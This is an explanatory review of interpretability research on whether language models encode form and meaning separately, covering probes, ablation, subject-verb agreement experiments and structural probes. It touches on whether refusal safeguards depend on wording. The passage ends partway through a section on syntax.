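# Separating form from content in language models, and whether safety measures can target meaning rather than wording

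## What are form and content, and what would it mean for a model to keep them apart?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It turns the text into long lists of numbers that represent both the wording of a sentence (its form) and its meaning (its content). Researchers study how far a model represents the two separately, so that one could change without the other. This matters for safety because developers use examples to teach models to refuse harmful requests and to build detectors that flag them. Each example has a particular wording, and a safeguard that depends on that wording may fail when the wording changes.

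Form is how a writer says something, including the syntax, style, format, language and register (the variety of language suited to a situation, such as formal, casual or technical). Content is what the writer says or asks for, which a good paraphrase or translation preserves. For example, someone can write "Tell me how to boil an egg", "How do I boil an egg?", "I should be grateful for instructions on the boiling of an egg", "hey how d'you do a boiled egg", or, in German, "Wie kocht man ein Ei?". These requests differ in sentence type, vocabulary, register and language, but the same short recipe would satisfy all five writers.

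### Hidden states and the tools for studying them

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, often thousands of numbers long, called the token's hidden state. A hidden state is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies, such as from casual to formal. A subspace covers several dimensions, for properties too complex to fit on one line. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) divides the space into a concept subspace, meant to hold all the information about a concept such as grammatical number, and everything at right angles to it.

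Most of this work assumes that models store properties linearly. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) write the hidden state as a sum. Each feature of a text, such as being a question or being about dogs, has a value and its own vector, and the hidden state is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. It is unsettled how widely this assumption holds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, that some features are roughly linear directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all are. It adds that directions can drift between layers or languages.

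A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to test whether a property can be read from them. To build good training and test data, they use minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one property and match in the rest. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) pairs "We must carefully observe the rules" with "We can barely see the stars", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. It also pairs the first sentence with a paraphrase, "The rules must be followed with care", and with translations into six languages.

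Other tools change the hidden state. Ablation by projection removes the part of it that lies along a chosen direction. For a hidden state h and a direction f, the result is h − (h·f / |f|²) f, where h·f is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. To change a model's behaviour, researchers can also add a steering vector to its hidden states while it runs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can then inspect these features or switch them off one at a time.

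### Four tests of separation

"The model separates form from content" can mean several things, and some are much harder to establish than others. From weakest to strongest:

1. Decodability: a probe can read the property from hidden states.
2. A subspace of its own: some part of the space holds this property and little of the other, so that in the form subspace, for instance, sentences with the same structure lie close together whatever they mean.
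3. Double dissociation: removing the form subspace harms only functions that need form, and removing the content subspace harms only functions that need content.
4. Behavioural dependence: what the model does varies with one property and not with the other.

Double dissociation comes from neuroscience. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes it as the field's gold standard for showing that two functions rely on separable machinery. Damage to one brain region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a different region does the reverse. Both results are needed because, with only one, the spared function might simply be harder to disrupt.

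Behavioural dependence matters most for a safeguard. A model that passed this test on content would treat all five egg requests alike and respond differently to a request for something else in the same wording.

### Two overlapping directions

A hidden state with only two numbers is enough to show why the tests come apart. Let content lie along c = (1, 0) and form along f = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and they overlap, since c·f = 0.6. A sentence with three units of content and two of form has the hidden state

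h = 3c + 2f = (4.2, 1.6).

Computing h·c, the obvious way to measure content, gives 4.2 instead of 3. The extra 1.2 comes from the two units of form multiplied by the overlap of 0.6. A more formal version of the same request would therefore appear to have more content.

Suppose a researcher tries to remove this leak by projecting f out. Since h·f = 3.8, the hidden state becomes h − 3.8f = (1.92, −1.44). No form remains, but the reading along c has dropped to 1.92. The projection has removed the leak and also 36 per cent of the true content, because part of c lay along f.

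The vector (1, −0.75) is a better readout for content. It is at right angles to f, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so its result doesn't depend on form, and applied to the original h it gives exactly 4.2 − 1.2 = 3. Similarly, the vector (0, 1.25) reads out form without picking up content, and gives 2. Overlapping directions can therefore be perfectly distinguishable, even though crudely removing one damages the other. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy", and state the general condition that the vector representing one feature must be nearly orthogonal to the vectors that read out the others. The representing vectors may overlap with each other.

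Some overlap is unavoidable if a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, because at most d vectors can be orthogonal to one another in d dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active in any one text, linear probes can approximately recover all of them from a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the overlapping features interfere with one another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the ideal case for steering, in which unrelated concepts occupy orthogonal directions and pushing along one doesn't affect the others. In practice, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, orthogonality is rarely perfect.

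The damage from a projection also depends on what comes after it. The readout (1, −0.75) still gives 3 when applied to the ablated vector (1.92, −1.44), because it never responded to f. Only a readout fixed along c is damaged. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove more generally that retraining an unregularised linear classifier after the removal gives the same predictions for all projections that delete the same subspace. The choice of projection matters if the later part of the network stays frozen, as it normally does in experiments on language models.

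Their remedy is an oblique projection, which slides each point along the unwanted direction until it reaches a chosen target, whereas an ordinary projection moves the point at a right angle to the target. In the example, sliding h along f until it meets the line of c gives (3, 0), which removes the form and keeps all the content. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) showed earlier that even the removal that changes the data least on average is generally oblique. That removal makes the average hidden state the same for every class of the concept, which is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. Holstege and colleagues also require the removal to preserve the link between the hidden states and a wanted label. One of their motivating cases is a program that screens job applications, where deleting gender from the hidden states can also delete information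 about professions because the two are correlated in real data.

### Why passing one test does not settle the next

Two properties can be decodable without having separate subspaces. If most polite sentences in a dataset are requests, a probe for politeness and a probe for requests can both score well using the same direction. Probes can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers introduced control tasks for this reason. These tasks give each word a random label and test how well the same probe predicts those labels.

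Even when a property has a subspace, removing it may also remove other information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe for a linguistic property on BERT, an early language model, and projected out the directions it had found. They repeated this until no new probe did better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. For syntactic dependency labels, which mark relations such as subject and object, the procedure removed 738 directions, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1 to 7.1 per cent. Removing 738 random directions lowered it almost as much, to 12.3 per cent. When the researchers supplied the labels again and retrained the output stage, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so the procedure had removed more than the labels.

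A model could pass the test of double dissociation and still act on the wrong property. Form and content could occupy completely separate subspaces while the part of the network that determines whether the model refuses draws on the form subspace. Separation allows later layers to use one without the other, but only an experiment on behaviour can show which they use. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give a harmless example of behaviour that seems to follow form. A model that answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical string with the same sequence of parts of speech. The word "Paris" alone might produce that answer, so they also compared sentence patterns across subject areas.

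The widest gap is between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could tell from BERT's final hidden states whether a word began a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Removing fine-grained parts of speech cut it to 12.3 per cent, while an equally large random deletion cut it only to 56.5 per cent. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for prediction.

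Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, reproduced the gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses, in a setting where they knew the right answer in advance. They trained small transformers (the standard architecture of language models) to close nested brackets in the correct order. A probe could recover how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, yet projecting that information out did not reduce accuracy. The models depended instead on a single link in the attention mechanism, the component that moves information between positions. Masking the link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while masking a random link lowered it by 0.014. These networks had only two layers, and larger ones may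 distribute the computation more widely.

Neither experiment proves that the model never uses the information, because an ablation tests only what happens after the point where the information is removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicate that nesting depth helps set up the attention link that the answer depends on.

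Probes can also mislead about which features drive a model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a truthfulness probe into features, then switched features off. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the answers. Choosing features by both direction and activation changed the answer in 17.6 per cent of cases, almost three times as often as choosing by direction alone. Probes can also miss information that affects the answer. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found hidden states from which probes recovered little about the count, even though replacing those states with the corresponding ones from another image flipped the model's answer. A probe's failure to detect a property is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

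### Paraphrase and the linguists' dispute

All of these tests need pairs of sentences that differ in form but share content, and the content matches only approximately. Paraphrasing "We must carefully observe the rules" as "The rules must be followed with care" removes who has to follow them. Changing the tense of the egg question to "How did people boil eggs?" turns a request for a recipe into a question about history. Mood and politeness can also affect meaning, since "Could you leave?" makes it easier for the hearer to decline than "Leave" does. Shaib and colleagues concede that syntax and meaning are difficult to separate completely, and limit their claims to part-of-speech patterns that could fit many meanings.

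Linguists have long disagreed about how deep this entanglement goes. The generative tradition that began with Noam Chomsky holds that syntax is autonomous, a largely self-contained system whose principles do not refer to meaning or use. Cheng (2007), in *The autonomy of syntax*, illustrates this view with Dutch, where the inflected verb of a main clause must come second, whether a subject, an object or an expression of time comes first. Moving the verb there has no effect on interpretation, so the rule seems to be purely formal. Opponents of autonomy point to cases like Bemba, a Bantu language in which agreement between subject and verb depends partly on whether the subject is human. Cheng replies that an autonomous system can still interact with others, as vision interacts with emotion. In a mailing-list post titled *autonomous syntax*, the linguist Frederick Newmeyer (1997) went further,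 writing that autonomy concerns the relation between "form and form" and that even a very close fit between form and meaning would be compatible with it.

Construction grammarians take the opposite view. They regard a language as a large network of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a function, and hold that grammatical patterns themselves have meanings. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, apply this view to language models. They object to tests that treat meaning as a logical formula, partly because formal logic has no natural way to represent commands, questions or wishes. Meaning also affects grammar in ordinary English. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) gives the example "a group of students is/are crossing the street", where "are" agrees with the sense of several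 students and "is" agrees with the singular noun "group".

If constructionists are right, exact paraphrase does not exist. Adele Goldberg's 1995 principle of no synonymy holds that two constructions with different syntax must differ in meaning or in pragmatics, which concerns context and use. Golla (2011), in *difference in form without difference in meaning*, traces the idea further back, to Leonard Bloomfield, who supposed that there are "no actual synonyms". Leclercq and Morin (2023), in *No equivalence*, defend the principle with the pair "Tom spread the bread with butter" and "Tom spread butter on the bread". Only the first implies that butter covers the whole slice.

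Critics point to "I think that the sky is blue" and "I think the sky is blue". An experiment on such pairs tested for two proposed differences, in emotional engagement and in distance in time, and found neither. Leclercq and Morin answer that the version with "that" belongs to more formal and written language, and they count this social signal as part of a construction's meaning. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether register belongs to form, which would make the two sentences paraphrases, or to meaning, as constructionists hold. This matters for experiments because a model that responds differently to two such sentences may be reacting to a real, if small, difference in what they convey.

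## What do errors of subject-verb agreement reveal about grammar and meaning inside a model?

In English, a present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number, so we write "the key is" but "the keys are". The structure of the sentence determines which noun the verb agrees with, however far away that noun is. In "the key to the cabinets is rusty", the verb agrees with "key", although the plural "cabinets" is closer. A model that matched the verb to the most recent noun would continue "the key to the cabinets" with "are", while a model that tracked the subject would continue it with "is". Both methods give the right answer for "the key is rusty", so distinguishing them requires a sentence with an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number.

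People make this mistake too. Speakers who hear "the key to the cabinets" and must complete the sentence sometimes continue with "are", and readers are less likely to notice the error in "the key to the cabinets are" than in "the key to the cabinet are". Psychologists call this agreement attraction.

Agreement is convenient to study because a verb is either singular or plural, the right answer is clear, and minimal pairs differ by a single letter. A noun's number is part of its content as well as its form, since "keys" means more than one key. The verb's number is closer to pure form because it usually repeats what the subject has already conveyed. Agreement experiments therefore test whether a model can use the structure of a sentence to match the verb's number to the subject's, whatever else the words mean.

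### From scores to mechanisms

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg applied this test to neural networks in 2016, using LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). LSTMs were widely used before transformers, and they read a sentence one word at a time, updating a memory as they go. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) recount that the 2016 study's LSTMs, when trained specifically to predict a verb's number, could do so across intervening nouns but made more errors when one of those nouns was a plural attractor.

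A model could still score well by relying on familiar combinations of words, since keys are often rusty and cabinets rarely are. In 2018 Gulordava and colleagues tested this with an LSTM trained only to predict the next word. They took 41 English sentences and made nine nonsensical versions of each, replacing the content words with random words of the same part of speech and inflection. For example, "the key to the cabinets" might become "the cloud to the uncles", which still requires "is". The LSTM gave the correct verb form the higher probability in 81.0 per cent of the original sentences and 74.1 per cent of the nonsensical ones, where guessing would score 50. It therefore kept more than three-quarters of its advantage over guessing when the sentences no longer made sense. A newer study, *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), uses invented nouns such as "wug" and "wugs",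 which are unlikely to have appeared beside any particular verb in a model's training data.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) examined the same LSTM to find where its errors began. They trained probes to predict, from the network's internal state at each word, whether the verb should be singular or plural. In sentences the network got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, they did worse than chance.

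The researchers then tried to correct the state at the subject. They paused the network there, measured how far the probe's prediction was from the correct grammatical number, shifted the state slightly to reduce that error, and let the network process the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the original sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on the nonsensical ones. (The starting figures come from their replication, which scored slightly below Gulordava's.) The probe had evidently found information that the network used. However, even though the researchers used the right answer to make every correction, the network still chose the wrong verb in about 15 per cent of the original sentences. Either the shift was too small or the network also used other information.

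In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues studied transformers. They divided the probability of the wrong verb form by that of the right one, then switched the subject from singular to plural or back. They defined the effect as the relative change in this ratio. For example, if a model makes the right form 20 times as probable as the wrong one after both kinds of subject, the ratio goes from 1/20 to 20, because the switch makes the wrong form right. This is a 400-fold increase, or an effect of 399. In versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the effect was between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject. It was smaller when a phrase containing another noun came between them and larger when an adverb did, perhaps because adverbs signal that a verb is coming.

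To locate the mechanism, they left the sentence unchanged and set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had with the other subject. They found two patterns in GPT-2 and a related model, Transformer-XL. When subject and verb were adjacent, the influence of the most important neurons grew towards the last layers. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the influence peaked at the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then disappeared. Lakretz and colleagues had found a similar division between short-distance and long-distance agreement in LSTMs in 2019. A third transformer, XLNet, showed only one pattern, possibly because it was trained to predict words in many different orders. Models can thus use more than one mechanism for the same grammatical rule, depending on the sentence and on how the model was trained.

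### Reversing the number of a subject

Most of these interventions changed the models' answers only modestly. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) tried to reverse the answers. They tested BERT, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, on sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". They counted an answer as correct if BERT gave the higher probability to "is" after a singular subject or to "are" after a plural one.

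They first found a number subspace by iterative nullspace projection, which Elazar and colleagues had used to erase linguistic properties from BERT. They collected 4,000 hidden states from the subject's position, each a 768-dimensional vector, and trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, gave a first direction, b₁. They projected this direction out of the data and trained a second probe on what was left, which gave a direction b₂ at right angles to the first. Repeating this k times produced k directions, which together span the subspace.

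The second step moved each hidden state h towards the opposite side of that subspace:

h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ), where λⱼ = h·bⱼ

Each λ is the coordinate of h along one of the directions, and α sets the strength of the change. If a coordinate is 3, then with α = 1 it becomes 0, which is ordinary ablation by projection. With α = 2 it becomes −3, a mirror image, and with α = 5 it becomes −12. The part of h at right angles to the subspace stays the same.

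If ablation removes number information, BERT's accuracy should fall to about 50 per cent, the level expected from chance. If reflection replaces singular with plural, accuracy should fall towards zero, because BERT should consistently choose the wrong verb. Reflection is the stricter test because many kinds of damage can reduce a model's accuracy to chance, but few would make it wrong nearly every time.

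BERT chose the right verb in 91.7 per cent of sentences before the intervention. After Hao and Linzen changed the hidden states of all words at layer 8, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6 per cent. They used eight directions and α = 5 for this result, which had the largest effect, but milder settings showed the same pattern. They also got similar results with 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points.

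Changing only the subject's hidden state at layer 8 was much less effective, and BERT still chose the right verb in 57.5 per cent of sentences. Hao and Linzen traced this to redundant cues. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only the word "author" shows that the subject is singular, and changing its hidden state in any of layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Changing the hidden state of "author" had no effect on this sentence, and neither did changing those of "author" and "admires" together, because BERT had already spread the information to other positions.

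In layers 10 to 12, the subspace found at the subject's position had no effect anywhere. The researchers suspected that by then BERT had moved the information to the position of the missing verb, so they trained new probes there. Reflecting the hidden states at layer 12 along the new directions cut accuracy to 7.6 per cent.

Such a strong intervention might have changed much more than number. To check, they applied it to "number-neutral" words, meaning everything except nouns and verbs, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting words. Perplexity did not rise, whereas the same operation on a random eight-dimensional subspace multiplied it by 52.8 on average. The number subspace therefore holds little that BERT needs to predict those words. But the test leaves out nouns and verbs, the words that carry number. "Author" and "authors" also tend to appear in different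 contexts, and the subspace might encode some of those differences.

Later work extends the result to newer and larger models. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, searched for directions along which hidden states vary strongly and that also affect the choice between "is" or "was" and "are" or "were". In six models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, removing a single direction weakened agreement, and flipping it reversed the preferred verb. Flipping it also inverted grammatical number throughout freely generated text, so the effect is not confined to one sentence template.

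The geometry may be less symmetrical than the reflection formula assumes. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features for plural nouns, plural subjects and upcoming plural verbs in Pythia-70M, a small open model. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs. The corresponding singular features were less effective. They inferred that the model marks plurals and treats a noun without the mark as singular, and they found similar results in two larger models. Finlayson and colleagues, by contrast, had suggested that plural verbs are GPT-2's default, because the model always favoured the correct verb by a larger margin after plural subjects.

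### Human and unhuman errors

If models find a verb's subject much as people do, they should make agreement errors in the same places. Von der Malsburg and Padó tested this on eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters. They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, which predicts how long people take to read the word. Each additional bit of surprisal means the word is half as probable.

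In "The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly were designed", the verb "were" is surprising because it doesn't agree with "slogan". Changing "poster" to "posters" lowered the verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits on average, which makes the wrong verb about five times as probable and cancels about a third of the 7.2 bits that the error adds after a singular subject. All eleven models showed the effect, as human readers do. Nine also showed a smaller effect when the subject was plural and the noun between it and the verb was singular. The reading experiment had not found this second effect in people, although two studies of speech have.

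The models matched people less well on relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", where the misleading noun, "marines", comes before "officer", the true subject of "want". People make the same errors here as before. Most of the models also gave "want" a higher probability after "marines" than after "marine", but none reproduced the whole human pattern. They showed other effects that people don't, and these differed between models. In the correct version, "The marine who the officers want to promote", the mismatched noun "marine" should make "want" harder to predict, if it has any effect. In ten of the eleven models, it made "want" easier to predict.

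The paper suggests several explanations. The verbs in the second experiment were less predictable, and the models that differed most from people were multilingual. Models may reproduce human errors because their training text contains them. In that case, the match on prepositional phrases would be weak evidence about how a model finds the subject.

Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, asked whether the visible shape of a word affects these errors. Syncretism is the use of one shape for several grammatical roles. In "the statue in the elves' gardens", the word "gardens" looks the same as it would as a subject, while the possessive "elves'" could not be a subject. English speakers make more errors after plurals like "gardens" than after plurals like "elves'", and the models showed the same pattern. Making "garden" plural lowered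 the surprisal of a wrong plural verb by 2.0, while making "elf's" plural lowered it by 0.5. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of shape, because "gardens" is also closer to the verb and heads its own phrase.

The results for other languages are weaker. German speakers make more errors when an attractor's article is "die", which can also mark a subject, than when it is "den", which in the plural can't. The models showed almost the same attraction in both cases, 0.60 with "die" and 0.66 with "den", though Turk and Neu count German among their successes. In Turkish, syncretism made no difference for the models, as it makes none for people, but the estimates were too uncertain to conclude much from them.

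The most interesting mismatch between people and the model was in Russian. The singular form "večerinki" ("of a party") looks like the plural subject form ("parties"), and it misleads Russian speakers more than the true plural "večerinok" ("of parties") does. The model barely showed this reversal. Turk and Neu suggest that it relied more on the surrounding syntax, which makes clear that "večerinki" is singular here. If so, the model was less misled by surface form than people were.

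### Does agreement depend on meaning?

The nonsensical sentences suggest that agreement depends little on meaning. Semantic attraction is a case where meaning could interfere. People find "the drawer with the knife cuts" more acceptable than "the drawer with the handle cuts". The drawer is the subject in both, but a knife is a plausible thing to cut with.

Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, studied the two kinds of attraction together. In "the drawer with the knives cut", the noun "knives" both matches the verb in number and is a plausible subject for it. They tested GPT-2 and a small network they built with only one attention head, the component that retrieves information from earlier words. In people and in the small network, the effects of number and meaning added up. A plural attractor made the wrong verb more acceptable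 by about the same amount whether or not the noun could plausibly cut something. This is what one would expect if number and meaning contributed separately to the prediction.

In GPT-2, one attention head showed attraction by number but not by meaning, and another showed the reverse. This resembles a double dissociation, but the researchers only observed where the heads attended and did not switch either off. A model also does not need separate heads for the two effects, since the small network produced both with a single head.

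Structural priming, in which a sentence makes its own structure more likely in the next sentence, is another way to look for structure apart from meaning. After "The girl gave the dog a bone", "The man sent his aunt a letter" becomes more likely than "The man sent a letter to his aunt". An implausible first sentence, such as "The bone gave the dog a girl", would make a stricter test, because familiar events could no longer explain the effect. Jumelet (2024) studied priming in models in *Finding Structure in Language Models* and concluded that abstract structure affects their predictions. Even priming from an implausible sentence would not settle the dispute between linguists, because "gave the dog a bone" and "sent his aunt a letter" both describe a transfer as well as sharing a structure, and construction grammarians hold that this meaning belongs to the structure itself.

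Meaning has a much larger influence when the structure is hard to follow. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, studied centre-embedded sentences, which place one clause in the middle of another. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one embedded clause, and their hardest sentences had six. They wrote 360 sentences, half of them implausible, such as "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted", and asked 9,720 questions about them. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models from 2024 and 2025 since overtaken by newer ones.

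With one or two embedded clauses, the models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. With three or more, they did better on the plausible ones, and with six the average gap was more than 9 percentage points. The gap varied greatly with the question. When asked what a particular character did, the models were right 78.8 per cent of the time for plausible sentences and 51.2 per cent for implausible ones. Some answers contradicted the sentence, as when a teacher read a mailman his rights and Gemini answered that nobody in the sentence directly did so.

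The paper concludes that models abandon structure in favour of plausibility as sentences become more complex. Two of its results complicate this conclusion. Questions such as "What did the entity that was chased do?", which require tracing one clause through another, showed a gap of only 1.8 points. On questions about the final consequences of a character's involvement, the models did better with implausible sentences, scoring 20.4 per cent, against 14.8 per cent with plausible ones.

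The sentences in each pair also share a structure but often use different nouns and verbs, and are therefore not strict minimal pairs. The implausible ones contain rarer verbs such as "echolocated", so unfamiliar words could account for part of the gap. Twenty-four volunteers answered questions on a small sample, and plausibility helped them at some levels and hindered them at others.

Claude answered more accurately when it could reason in writing first, especially for implausible sentences. On the easiest questions about the most deeply nested sentences, its score rose from 80.9 to 94.6 per cent for plausible sentences and from 43.0 to 91.9 per cent for implausible ones. The structure was therefore available to the model, but its quick answers often did not follow it. Comprehension questions also test more than grammar, since a model can choose the right verb form and still give the wrong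 answer about who chased whom.

### Decodable but unused

Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia-70M does not use all the information about grammatical number that can be decoded from it. Some of the features that mark plural nouns, which a researcher could read as "plural", play no part in choosing between "is" and "are".

The bracket experiments by Sharma and colleagues are a starker example. Besides nesting depth, they probed the distance between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting. Removing the two dimensions that best encoded this distance did not reduce accuracy, while removing two random dimensions reduced it by 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the best eight dimensions reduced accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random ones. In BERT, by contrast, changing the subspace found by the probe reversed the model's answers.

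The network does use such directions earlier, to find the right bracket. When the researchers removed these directions from the vectors that attention uses to match brackets, attention to the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89.

They also trained four small transformers on sentences with one subject and up to three attractors. The models produced the right verb more than 99 per cent of the time, however many attractors there were, and a probe could read the subject's number almost perfectly. Blocking the single attention link from the verb back to the subject reduced three of the models to chance accuracy. The fourth used links in two layers, and failed when both were blocked. Sharma and colleagues present this as the same gap between decodable and used information, but they report no test that removes the number subspace in these models. The result shows that the route from subject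 to verb is essential, but not that the models leave the number read by the probe unused, and the task would be impossible without that number.

### From number to syntax, and to harm

Number is an unusually easy feature to find. It has two values, English usually marks it on the noun itself, and it helps a model predict the present-tense verbs in its training text. Much of syntax depends instead on relations between words, such as whether a noun is the subject or the object, and clauses can nest to any depth. Elazar and colleagues had to remove hundreds of directions from BERT to erase such relations. Schiffman's six models needed only one direction for agreement, but working out who received something took several dimensions at two different points in the network. A clean result for number therefore shows that a model can encode a grammatical feature linearly and rely on it, but researchers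 have to use whole sentences to test whether syntax as a whole has its own subspace.

It is also uncertain how far the result extends to other kinds of agreement. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) points towards a shared mechanism, but *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that models do worse on some difficult constructions than on others, which may mean that they rely on specific patterns or surface cues instead of a general rule. Hao and Linzen used a single sentence template and caution that other factors, such as familiar word combinations, may also influence the verb in natural text.

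Harmfulness is harder to isolate than grammatical number. No word ending marks it, people disagree about borderline cases, and harm varies in degree and kind. "How do I get into a locked house?" is harmless from someone who has lost their keys but harmful from a burglar. Minimal pairs are also difficult to build, because changing a request from harmless to harmful usually changes its topic and vocabulary. A model might still represent harmfulness along a single direction, but the agreement studies give no reason to assume that it does.

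The standard of evidence does carry over. If a direction encodes harmfulness, reversing it should make a model treat harmless requests as harmful and harmful ones as harmless. It should also disturb other predictions far less than a random change of the same size. The redundant cues in BERT suggest that intervening at one position may fail, because a request can signal harm in several places and the model may have already copied the information elsewhere. A researcher who tested only that position could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

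## Are syntax and meaning encoded in separate parts of a sentence's representation?

A few directions in a model's hidden states can encode whether a verb is singular or plural, but the syntax of a sentence includes all the relations between its words. Linguists often draw these relations as a tree of links. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", one link joins "chef" to "was", while "store" and "was" are four links apart even though they are adjacent. If a model has a subspace for syntax as a whole, that subspace should reflect these trees and ignore what the sentence is about.

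### Looking for trees in hidden states

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, searched for these trees with a tool they called a structural probe. It multiplies each word's hidden state by a matrix B, which they chose so that distances between words would match distances in the tree:

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Squared distance suits trees because, if each link were a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words would equal the number of links between them, by Pythagoras's theorem. Connecting the words by the shortest possible set of links would then recover the tree. Hewitt and Manning found a suitable matrix for BERT and ELMo, another early language model, but not for the simpler representations they used as baselines. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with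 Structural Probes* cautions that a probe shows only that a model encodes something in a form that kind of probe can extract.

A probe might also use meaning to guess the structure. In ordinary text, it could link "drank" to "coffee" just because people drink coffee. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by replacing many words with pronounceable made-up ones, as Lewis Carroll did in his poem "Jabberwocky". They kept the grammatical endings, so the trees stayed the same. They then took probes trained on normal sentences and tested them on the nonsense ones.

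One type of probe found 15.4 percentage points fewer of the correct links on average, though with BERT it still beat a baseline by 20.4 points. The structural probe lost more of its advantage. With BERT, its lead over a baseline that ignored the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037 on a correlation scale. With GPT-2, it did slightly worse than linking each word to the next. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that existing probes mix syntax with meaning. They did not conclude that the models lack syntax, since probes trained on invented words might have done better.

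Later work found other ways structural probes fail to capture abstract syntax. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the probes tend to link words that are close together and represent deeply nested structures poorly, although they clearly beat the baselines. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy for each grammatical relation separately in five models. The probes did best on set phrases and worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Accuracy depended mostly on how far apart the words were and how varied the governing words were in meaning. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models and found that probing results did not predict how well a model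 handled English syntax. Structural probes therefore show that much of syntax is decodable, but not that it has its own subspace.

### Syntax twins and centroids

Acevedo and colleagues instead tried to separate syntax from meaning by averaging sentence vectors. Averaging the vectors of many sentences that share a structure but have unrelated meanings should cancel out the meanings and leave the structure. Averaging the vectors of translations of a single sentence should likewise leave its meaning.

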